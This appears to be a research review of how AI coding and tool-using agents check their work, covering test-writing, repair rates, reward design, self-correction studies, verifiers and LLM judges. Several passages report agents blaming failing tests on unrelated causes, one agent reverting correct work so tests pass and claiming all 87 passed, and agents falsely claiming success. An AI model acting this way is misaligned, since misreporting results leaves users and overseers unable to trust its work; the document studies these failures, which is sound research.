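Agents found earlier mistakes even harder to notice. After a stage failed, they never noticed the error during the next stage in 94.9% of cases. When they ended that next stage with a passing test, the work passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. They mostly tested the newest request and seldom retested the earlier work it built on.

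### Can a model write a test that separates right from wrong?

A useful test, unlike the 1994 test for the date bug, passes on correct code and fails on faulty code. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models can generate reliable test suites. Luo and colleagues cite it as evidence that current models can struggle to write tests that distinguish correct programs from ones with realistic faults.

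Cuadron and Gupta collected pairs of finished implementations, one correct and one incorrect, that the same model had written for the same request. Ten models reviewed the code without knowing which model had written it. The correct version passed the reviewer's tests and the incorrect version failed them in only 4% to 19% of the pairs, depending on the reviewer.

The reviewers' verdicts were little better, averaging 53% correct when guessing would have given 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Asking a second agent to approve the work therefore doesn't solve the problem, at least when the reviewer has only the request and the code.

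These pairs are a hard test because the wrong implementations came from runs in which an agent had already tested and submitted the code, so the obvious errors were mostly gone. A model that does badly here might still write tests that catch cruder mistakes, but the mistakes in these pairs are the kind that reach users.

### Failures that agents explain away

Agents sometimes submit their work even after a check exposes the error. In at least 43 of the 300 wrong submissions in Cuadron and Gupta's study (14.3%), a test that decided the grade appeared by name in the agent's own results and was still failing the last time it appeared. The true share is probably higher, since agents often print only a summary without the names of the failed tests.

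Wang and colleagues' labels show that in 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent justified stopping by attributing the failure to a problem that was unrelated to its work or existed before it. This is sometimes true, and 45.2% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests for the new behavior. An agent can easily find out by running the same test on the code as it was before its changes, but agents did this in only 23 of the 321 cases.

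*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports the same behavior on Terminal-Bench 4, a newer version of the command-line benchmark. It examined 45 failed tasks and found that the agent usually kept track of its progress but had no reliable way to verify that it was finished. In three cases, the agent noticed a discrepancy during its own checks and then stopped, blaming a defect in its test setup, a problem it believed it had already fixed, or behavior that existed before it began.

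Checking the older code isn't always enough, because the failing test itself may be out of date. In another BOBA chain, Claude Fable 5 had correctly removed a colon from the way a program formats certain text, but two of the project's visible tests still required it. A later request was only for a way to format lists and didn't mention the part with the colon. While working on that request, the agent saw the two tests fail and confirmed that they had failed before it started. It then put the colon back "so all tests pass", which broke two features it had built correctly earlier, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

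### From detection to repair

Even when a check exposed a real error, the agents in Luo and colleagues' study repaired the candidate only about half the time. The repair rate varied much more between models than the detection rate did, from 23.65% for Qwen3.5-9B to 75.68% for GLM-5.2. Across the ten models, the repair rate correlated with final accuracy at 0.98. This doesn't prove that better repair caused the higher accuracy, since the models that repaired more also tended to produce more correct candidates in the first place.

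Still, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the candidate, an agent's first complete version, and the final solution. It rose by at least 14.6 points for every model. Even agents with weak checks would do much worse if they had to submit the candidate. Luo and colleagues took this as a reason to train models on both checking and repair.

Cuadron and Gupta tested how much of the problem comes from missing information. After a wrong submission, they told the agent that external verification had failed, without saying what was wrong, and gave it one chance to fix the work. The five models repaired between 29% and 45% of these submissions. For two of the models, they repeated the message after each failed repair. The repair rate rose from 30% to between 54% and 59% over eight rounds, with little gain after the fourth. Naming the failed tests once worked as well as about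 three rounds of the original message.

Agents also failed the next request less often when they had fixed their mistake, at 3% to 12% of the time compared with 23% to 31% when they hadn't. Some of that gap may arise because mistakes that are hard to repair come before harder requests. In a separate comparison, three of the models attempted the same requests on the original developers' code and failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on code with one of their own undetected mistakes.

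## Why would an agent leave an available check unused?

Sometimes a check isn't worth running. It takes time and money, it can miss mistakes, and a false alarm can lead an agent to break correct work. But agents also skip checks that would have helped the user, and reinforcement learning can make this more common even when nobody intends it.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple inequality shows when a check pays for itself. It is only an illustration, and agents don't necessarily calculate anything like it. Let:

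- *p* be the chance that the work is wrong
- *d* be the detection rate, the share of wrong work in which the check shows an error
- *r* be the repair rate, the share of detected errors that the agent fixes
- *V* be the value of a correct result
- *H* be the value of an honest report that the work failed
- *f* be the chance that the check shows an error in correct work
- *L* be the average loss from such a false alarm
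- *C* be the cost of running the check

The check is worth running if:

*pdrV* + *pd*(1 − *r*)*H* − (1 − *p*)*fL* > *C*

The first term is the gain from mistakes the agent fixes, the second is the gain from mistakes it finds and admits but can't fix, and the third is the harm from false alarms. A wrong result that nobody notices counts as zero.

Suppose a correct bug fix is worth $100 to the user. An honest failure report is worth $30, because the user can give the job to someone else instead of relying on broken code. The check costs $1, detects 60% of mistakes and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct work. The agent breaks the correct work after one false alarm in five, so each false alarm loses $20 on average. The dollar amounts are invented, but the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the 50% repair rate in the first two rows below are close to the averages that Luo and colleagues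 measured.

| Situation | Chance wrong | Repair rate | Gain from repairs | Gain from honest reports | Harm from false alarms | Net, after the $1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug fix | 30% | 50% | $9.00 | $2.70 | $1.40 | +$9.30 |
| Very easy edit | 2% | 50% | $0.60 | $0.18 | $1.96 | −$2.18 |
| Bug that is hard to repair | 30% | 10% | $1.80 | $4.86 | $1.40 | +$4.26 |
| Ordinary bug fix, useless test | 30% | n/a | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$1.00 |

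The check would be worth running on the ordinary fix at any price below $10.30. The agent should skip it for the very easy edit, even if it is free, because false alarms do more harm than the few real detections prevent. Higher stakes alone don't change this, since breaking correct work then does more damage too. A check with fewer false alarms might be worth running. The 1994 test for the date bug would belong in the last row.

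For the bug that is hard to repair, training that rewards only correct results and penalizes checks would discourage a check that the user wants. The check is worth $4.26 to the user, mainly because it leads to an honest report. But an outcome reward gives an honest report of failure zero, the same as a false claim of success. Without the $4.86 for honest reports, the check loses $0.60.

### Cases where skipping is reasonable

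An Anthropic engineer built a scaffold in which one agent writes an application and a separate evaluator agent clicks through it looking for bugs. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator found meaningful problems throughout the work. With the newer Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the first agent handled reliably, though it still helped on harder ones. This is the engineer's account of a few projects and includes no error rates, but it fits the inequality, in which the value of a check falls as *p* falls.

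Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) measured a similar tradeoff in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, factual questions and let it look up documents before answering. A correct answer earned 1 point without a lookup and between 0.1 and 0.65 points with one. Always looking things up raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but lowered the average score slightly, from 0.226 to 0.213. The best policy is to look something up only when the improvement in accuracy outweighs the lost points.

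Deciding whether to look something up before answering is much like deciding whether to check finished work. In this experiment, though, a lookup meant losing a third or more of the answer's value. Few developers would give up that much of a bug fix's value to run one test, so the result shows that skipping a check can be right, but not that it usually is.

### How a tiny penalty becomes a strong signal

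Many developers train agents with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group's. The result is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard version, in which a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage.

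Suppose an agent attempts the date bug eight times and fixes it every time, but tests its fix in only four of the runs. Every reward is 1 and the mean is 1, so every advantage is zero, and this group gives the model no incentive to test more or less often. *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains a model to judge other agents' work, similarly notes that if the reward depends only on a correct verdict, the model gets the same reward for guessing right as for investigating first.

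Now suppose the developer subtracts 0.01 for each check to save computing time. The four runs with a check earn 0.99 and the other four earn 1. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantage is −1 for the runs with a check and +1 for the rest. A group with four right answers and four wrong ones would have the same advantages, so in this group training discourages the check as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer. Cutting the penalty to 0.0001 would make no difference, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion.

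The penalty matters much less when checks change the outcome. If the four runs with a check are right but two of the four others are wrong, each run with a check has an advantage of about +0.57 after the 0.01 penalty. This suggests that the danger grows as a model improves, because more groups will consist entirely of correct runs, and in those groups only the penalty distinguishes one run from another.

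This arithmetic doesn't show that any particular company's agents lost the habit this way. Developers can also guard against losing it. The training for *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent, penalizes long runs, but only successful ones that exceed a token allowance. Before the penalty can matter, the training software also discards groups whose runs all succeeded or all failed. In the remaining groups, a successful run that used many tokens on testing can still receive slightly less reward than a shorter one.

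This arithmetic doesn't reward honesty. An agent that admits failure and one that falsely claims success both receive zero reward, so they get the same advantage, which is negative if some runs in the group succeed and zero if every run fails.

### Pressure without a penalty

Training can also discourage tool calls when the reward doesn't penalize them, possibly because of a limit on length. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained models that search for information before answering. In one run that gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the average number of tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4. With a reward that required an exact match, the average dipped but ended at 6.2.

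The paper hypothesizes that the limit of 8,192 generated tokens acted as a hidden penalty. An agent that reached the limit never finished its answer and scored zero, so shorter runs earned more on average. In every run, reaching the limit and failing to give a usable answer were almost perfectly correlated. This supports the hypothesis, but the experiment didn't test whether searches would recover without the limit. The shorter runs weren't obviously worse, since accuracy on new questions rose from 9.2% to 35.2%.

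A second possible reason is that difficult tasks lead to both more tool calls and more failures. Suppose five of eight runs succeed after one test each, while three fail after four tests each because the agent kept running into trouble. The advantage is about +0.77 for each successful run and −1.29 for each failed one. The five tests in successful runs receive a total of +3.9, and the twelve in failed runs receive −15.5. The net training signal therefore discourages testing, even though most runs succeeded and every test may have given accurate information.

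*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves a general version of this result. In the form of GRPO it studies, the total credit on tool calls is negative exactly when failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. A turn is one stretch of model output between tool results. A common way of averaging over tokens can worsen the problem by giving longer runs more weight. In 73.6% of training batches, this weighting changed the total credit from positive to negative.

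The paper also describes training a small Qwen model to solve mathematics problems with the help of code. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The agent kept calling tools about as often as before, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully. A revised training method, which includes a correction for negative credit, raised average accuracy by 3.61 points on one model and 4.61 on another. The method changes three things at once, so these gains don't show how much harm the negative credit did by itself.

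Kang and colleagues also found that tool use stayed fairly steady during reinforcement learning. They first trained a model to imitate example runs, about a quarter of which used a tool. The model used tools in about 27% of its runs when reinforcement learning began, and in 20% to 35% throughout. On about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool, every run with a tool failed. The corresponding figure for runs without a tool was about 25%.

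Part of that gap may reflect the different numbers of runs, since two runs are more likely than six to all fail. Either way, those tool calls got an advantage of zero or below, so training was unlikely to make them more common. These measurements were taken during training, not in a controlled test of what caused the low rate.

### Visual agents that stopped zooming in

The best evidence that training can remove an agent's habit of using a tool comes from agents that answer questions about images. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started with Mini-o3, a model that had already learned to zoom in on parts of an image. They trained it on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects is higher or which way a person is facing. The agent could zoom in or answer directly, and the reward depended on the answer.

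At first the agent zoomed in during about 20% of its runs. After 80 training steps, it did so in about 2%, while its accuracy on a separate set of 5,250 questions rose to 59.2%, from 54.5% before training. Kim and colleagues then repeated the training with different rules:

| Training | Runs that used the tool, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | 0% throughout | 58.1% |
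| Bonus for correct runs that used the tool | About 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Encouragement to vary its outputs | About 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Same encouragement, tool banned | 0% throughout | 57.8% |

The bonus made the agent zoom in every time but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points over ordinary training. Partway through training, the agent with the bonus was zooming in about three times as much per question but kept looking at the same areas of each picture. On another test of spatial reasoning, its accuracy fell from 77.6% before training to 74.5%.

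Encouraging varied outputs worked best, even though the agent had almost stopped zooming by the end of training. The same encouragement didn't help when the zoom tool was unavailable. Kim and colleagues conclude that using the tool early in training taught the model something it could later use without the tool. Encouraging variety for only the first 60 steps produced most of the gain, which supports their conclusion.

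They are less sure why the agent stopped zooming, but they hypothesize that answering directly is a shorter and easier way to get the same reward. They had tried to remove the bias against long runs, for instance by excluding runs that exceeded the turn limit instead of counting them as failures, but tool use fell anyway. It also fell nearly to zero when they trained on a larger set of 6,000 questions, and it declined in a different agent that answered questions about medical images. *ParaVT* (2026) reports an even faster drop in an agent that analyzes video, from 2.5 tool calls per run to none by the seventh training step.

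Experiments show that ordinary reinforcement learning can nearly eliminate an optional tool call, but the reason remains a hypothesis. Zooming in also differs from running a test, because it collects evidence before the agent answers, and the agent in these experiments could become more accurate without it. A coding agent can't always learn to tell from the code alone what a test would show, so losing the habit of running tests could do more damage. None of these studies measured the loss of that habit.

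### Rewards that produce too many calls or too few

The reward used in training can make an agent use tools more or less. In *ASTRA*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on jobs made up of several smaller tasks. They compared three rewards, keeping the starting model, data and other training settings the same.

The first reward was recall, the share of the required tasks that the agent completed. The second was precision, the number of completed tasks divided by the number of tool calls. The third was the F1 score, which combines the two:

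F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider a job with four tasks:

| What the agent does | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes one task with one call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Completes all four with four calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Completes all four with eight calls | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

When the reward was recall alone, extra calls weren't penalized, and the agents' runs quickly became so long that training collapsed. When it was precision alone, an agent that completed one task and stopped got the same reward as one that completed all four. The number of turns dropped sharply, and training later collapsed again. With F1 as the reward, the number of turns stayed stable and the agents continued to improve.

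Only the reward differed, so this is good experimental evidence that reward design can cause both overuse and underuse of tools. But the successful reward could still discourage verification. If the four extra calls in the last row are checks that confirm the work, they lower the F1 score from 1 to 0.67. A check would be worth that penalty only if it helped the agent complete another task.

Penalizing checks doesn't always eliminate them, either. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to read data files whose format it had to work out. The agent could run small tests to learn the format, or guess and run its code straight away. Each test reduced the reward for a correct answer. After training, the agent still always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when a wrong guess carried little penalty. The average number of tests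 fell from 2.67 to 2.13 per file, while accuracy rose from 95.8% to 99.7%.

In this task the tests often prevented a wrong guess. A file had three unknown format settings, and the most likely value of each was right only about two-thirds of the time. If the settings were independent, guessing the most likely value for all three would be right about 30% of the time. After training, the agent ran fewer tests but still tested first, unlike the visual agents that could manage without their tool.

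### Causes outside training

Agents may also skip checks when they seem to be running out of context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as it approached its context limit, a habit that engineers called "context anxiety". Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Cognition, an AI lab, had seen the model take shortcuts or leave work incomplete because it believed it was short of space, even when plenty remained.

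Summarizing the earlier conversation wasn't enough to stop the agent from finishing early, so Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold start a fresh agent with an empty context window and written notes from the previous one. When they ran the same scaffold with Opus 4.5, the agent no longer finished early and the fresh starts were no longer useful. The problem therefore depended on the model as well as the space left in the context window.

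These are engineers' observations, without published counts, and they concern unfinished work in general rather than skipped checks in particular. Final checks come at the end of a task, so an agent that stops early will probably skip some of them, but this is an inference that nobody has tested here.

Unclear tool descriptions are another possible cause. An agent learns what a tool does mainly from its name and description, so it may not recognize that a vaguely described tool could check its work. In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) gave agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 different sets of instructions for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting. The agents averaged 3.46 out of 10 for tool use with poor instructions and 6.25 with better organized ones.

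This was an experiment, but the better instructions also gave the agents a clearer role and more reference material, so the tool descriptions may account for only part of the gain. Across 300 conversations, the quality of the tool descriptions had a correlation of 0.47 with tool use. Other parts of the instructions also matter, because the tool-use score fell to 5.82 with a third set of instructions that added more safety rules but left the quality of the tool descriptions almost unchanged.

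Skipping a check can lower the score, but so can calling the wrong tool or misreading its output. Language models assigned the scores using software from ProofAgent.ai, the company Bousetouane is affiliated with. The results suggest that clear descriptions are worth trying, but they don't show how many skipped checks bad descriptions cause.

Overconfidence could lead an agent to skip a check even if it weighs the costs correctly. With the costs and rates of the ordinary bug fix above, a check is worth running when the chance of a mistake exceeds about 7%. If the true chance is 30% but the agent acts as though it were 5%, it will skip a check worth $9.30 to the user.

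Ding and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on factual questions differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 62 percentage points. When they corrected these confidence estimates and gave them to the model, its average score for deciding when to look something up rose slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293. Overconfidence might also make coding agents skip tests, but that is still a conjecture.

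## Can a model tell whether its work is right without running a check?

A model can sometimes tell, but not reliably. When it rereads its work, it may find a mistake, but it may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. On problems with a definite answer, most of the gains researchers reported in 2023 came from outside information, such as a test result, a web search or the answer key.

### Self-criticism in 2023

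In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, then criticize and rewrite it for up to four rounds, with no tools or extra training. In one example, the model wrote code that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. It then criticized the loop as slow, suggested a formula instead, and rewrote the code to use n(n+1)/2. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

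The gains were largest where quality is partly a matter of taste, such as writing an engaging reply. On grade-school math problems, they were between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of the math answers. When an outside source indicated whether an answer was wrong, the gain on math rose to more than 5 points. The models could fix some of their mistakes but seldom detected them without outside help.

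In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent attempt a task, receive a verdict, write a note about what went wrong and try again with the note in its prompt. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80% to 91%. But the verdict came from running up to six tests the model had written, so the agent wasn't relying on self-criticism alone. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the verdict came from comparing the agent's answer with the correct one.

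Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one attempt and 68% with the full method. With tests but no written notes, it still solved 60%. With notes but no tests, it solved only 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its code was already right and kept making harmful edits.

Weak tests also lowered accuracy on another set of Python problems, from 80% to 77%. On that set, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

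### Taking away the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that Reflexion and a similar method had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, the model never gets a chance to spoil a right answer, so accuracy can only rise. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction with that rule and then without it:

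| Model and test | First answer | Stops when the answer is correct | Model decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, math problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, math problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The improvement disappeared in every row. The collapse on common-sense questions is probably due to their multiple-choice format. The wrong options often look relevant, so a prompt to find problems with an answer can push the model toward another option.

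Self-correction did work on some problems. In one, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. GPT-3.5 subtracted the no-shows and then multiplied by 0.75, which counts them twice. When asked to look for problems, it found the mistake and corrected the total cost from $18 to $24. But across the full set of math problems, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

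Huang and colleagues also questioned one of the gains Madaan and colleagues had reported. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt clearly included the requirement to use all of them, so the model had better instructions on its second attempt. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first try. Self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

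### What tools add

Two other methods from 2023 gave the model outside evidence. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model checked its answer with a tool, wrote a critique based on the result and revised the answer. It used a code interpreter for math and Google for factual questions, where it went through up to three rounds. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's average score for matching the reference answers rose by 7.7 points.

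Gou and colleagues then kept the same prompts but removed the search tool, so the models had to supply the evidence from memory. ChatGPT's average gain shrank to about 2.3 points. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with the tool and nothing without it. Tool use mattered less on math, where ChatGPT's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it.

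Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, asked models to run their code, explain it line by line and use both the result and the explanation to find mistakes. Accuracy rose by up to 12 points on tasks with unit tests. It rose by 2 to 3 points on a database task without tests, where the model could still see what its query returned.

The 12-point figure is an upper limit for this method, and it was measured under favorable conditions. In one of the two tasks with tests, translating C++ programs into Python, the model saw all ten tests for each problem and revised only the programs that failed. An agent fixing the Django date bug would have to find or write the relevant test itself.

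### When a second look helps

Later work found that models can correct themselves under some conditions but not others. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without new evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school math, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. In many of the other cases it rose, sometimes by more than 25 points.

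A simple formula explains much of this. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the second look fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate

Llama-3.1-8B got 17.4% of the math problems right on its first try. On a second look, it fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, a gain of 25.5 points. A model that started at 80% would lose about 8 points at the same rates, because it would have four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix. At these rates, a second look lowers accuracy once more than about 65% of the first answers are right.

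Zhang also tested whether signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence, could show when to revise. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it always revised, but rose to 86.0% when a small trained classifier decided. So the first answer carries some information about its reliability. But a classifier for another model rejected every useful revision, leaving accuracy at 56.1%, whereas always revising would have given 83.7%. Zhang calls these classifier results exploratory because it isn't clear from the records that the test data were independent of the training data.

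The study is also limited because it includes no closed frontier models and uses different prompts and token limits for different models. One reasoning model often reached its 1,024-token limit before it finished reasoning, which may have affected its revisions.

Reasoning models often reconsider their work in the chain of thought they write before answering. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of these models and found that, in most cases, fewer than 2% of these reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These results concern what models do when prompted, but reinforcement learning can train them to correct themselves better.

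### Choosing among several candidates

Instead of revising one answer, a system can produce several and pick the best. This is called test-time verification, and the part that picks is called the verifier. Suppose each candidate has a probability *q* of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all *N* candidates are wrong is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one is right is:

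1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

This is the ceiling, because even a perfect verifier can't pick a right answer if none was generated. With *q* = 0.3 and *N* = 8, it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

An imperfect verifier can fall far short of this. Suppose it passes 90.25% of right candidates and catches 61.43% of wrong ones, the average rates that Luo and colleagues measured for agents checking their own work. The system picks at random among the candidates that pass, or among all of them if none do:

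| Candidates | Ceiling | Right after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 48% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% |
| 64 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Drawing more candidates soon stops helping, because more wrong candidates also pass. As the number of candidates grows, the system's accuracy approaches the probability that a passing candidate is right, which is 50% here. If the verifier caught 95% of wrong candidates, that limit would be 89%.

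Real candidates aren't independent either. If a model always misreads a requirement in the same way, all 64 attempts may contain the same mistake, and the true ceiling is much lower than the formula gives.

The simplest way to choose among several answers is to take the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of voting with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's answers. With nine responses for each method, voting got 88.2% of the math problems right and debate got 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. The extra attempts evidently helped more than the criticism did.

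### Verifiers that read and verifiers that run code

Programs rarely match word for word, but a system can run them and compare their outputs. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to choose among 64 candidate programs for each contest problem. The system runs all the programs on the same input, groups them by output, and gives a vote to every program in the largest group. After many inputs, it picks the program with the most votes, without anyone needing to know the right outputs in advance.

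The choice of inputs matters because right and wrong programs often give the same output on ordinary ones. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a 30-billion-parameter model to find inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. The model reads both programs, runs them, and writes a small generator meant to produce such an input. In training, the reward was 1 for a valid input that separated the programs, 0 for a valid input that didn't, and −1 for an invalid input.

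The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with Qwen3-30B writing the candidates:

| How the system chose | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.8 | 66.2 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| A model read and scored the programs | 61.9 | 68.0 | 29.3 | 13.6 | 32.8 |
| Ran them on randomly generated inputs | 70.2 | 70.4 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 40.1 |
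| Ran them on inputs from the trained verifier | 74.5 | 73.7 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 46.4 |

On average, the model that only read the programs did slightly worse than picking at random. Running the programs on random inputs beat a random pick by 5.9 points, and running them on the trained verifier's inputs beat it by 9.5.

The comparison gives running the code an advantage, because the reader was a general-purpose scoring model with 8 billion parameters and no special training in contest programming. A larger or specially trained reader might do better. But running the code on random inputs, which required no verifier training, also beat the reader on all five sets, so the verifier's training can't explain the whole gap.

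Voting picks the wrong program when most candidates share a mistake. The official tests can miss mistakes too. In one problem, a program had to remove neighboring pairs of numbers from a list and maximize the total of the differences within the pairs. Two candidates passed every official test, but on a new list of seven numbers from the verifier, one returned 159 and the other 167. The second used a shortcut that ignored which numbers were still neighbors, so the benchmark had counted a wrong program as right.

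### How likely do agents think they are to succeed?

A coding agent usually has one patch and must decide whether to trust it, whereas a verifier for contest problems can compare many programs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for the probability that a task would succeed. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software projects.

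The same model did the work and estimated its success, but in separate runs. One agent made an estimate before the work, after seeing the task and the project. A new agent made another estimate after the work, when it could also see the finished patch. Both could read files, search the code and look at its history, but couldn't run anything. In another version of the later review, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

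| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was too high. In an ordinary review after the work, the estimates were 34 to 55 points too high, with Gemini's the furthest off. Before the work, Gemini's were 77 points too high.

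An overconfident agent could still be useful if it gave higher estimates to good patches than to bad ones, because a user could then review the patches with the lowest estimates. Kaddour and colleagues measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a number below 0.5 means failures tend to get higher estimates than successes.

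Seeing the patch didn't improve the ranking. AUROC went from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, these differences are too small to show that the earlier estimates were better. But reading the finished code should give a reviewer a clear advantage over one who has seen only the task, and no such advantage appeared.

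One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the browser engine's exact name for the setting. After reading the patch, the reviewing agent found the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what made the task hard.

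Telling the reviewer to look for bugs sometimes helped. In another task, a patch added a book identifier to a list of fields to fetch, but it failed too. The ordinary reviewer gave it 85%, while the reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25% because a later function would still leave the identifier out of the result.

For GPT, however, hunting for bugs lowered the estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so it made the agent less overconfident without helping it tell them apart. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for bad patches, but this could be chance because there were so few tasks. The bug hunt also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

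Watching the work in progress didn't solve the problem either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell almost as much in failed runs as in successful ones.

### Judges that believe a confident message

Many developers use a language model as a judge to read an agent's trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani used two public collections of runs to test how well these judges detect false success.

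One collection, from the benchmark tau2-bench, contains 9,876 customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. The agents handle requests to an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. They failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted these failures by searching each closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot":

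| Service | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

These percentages are shares of failures, and false successes made up about 6% of all conversations. By model, they ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that an action must have worked instead of checking that it had.

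The other collection comes from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end, the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret its wording. Some scaffolds recorded "success" whenever the agent finished, so Advani used only the two that sometimes recorded "fail". Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

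Advani then asked five judge models, using five different prompts, to distinguish false successes from real ones in a sample of the tau2-bench conversations. The best AUROC was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. Sonnet scored 0.632 when given the benchmark's own description of the task, including the actions the agent should have taken. On AppWorld, where judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, the best score was 0.537. None of the judges could look in the database, which a separate evaluator agent that operates the product might be able to do.

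Confident wording seems to be part of the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1 for completeness, three of the judges rated messages that claimed success 0.27 to 0.36 higher than messages that admitted failure. Some gap is justified, since an agent that admits failure usually has failed. But the judges also regularly rated false claims of success as more complete than honest admissions of failure, even though the agent had failed in both cases.

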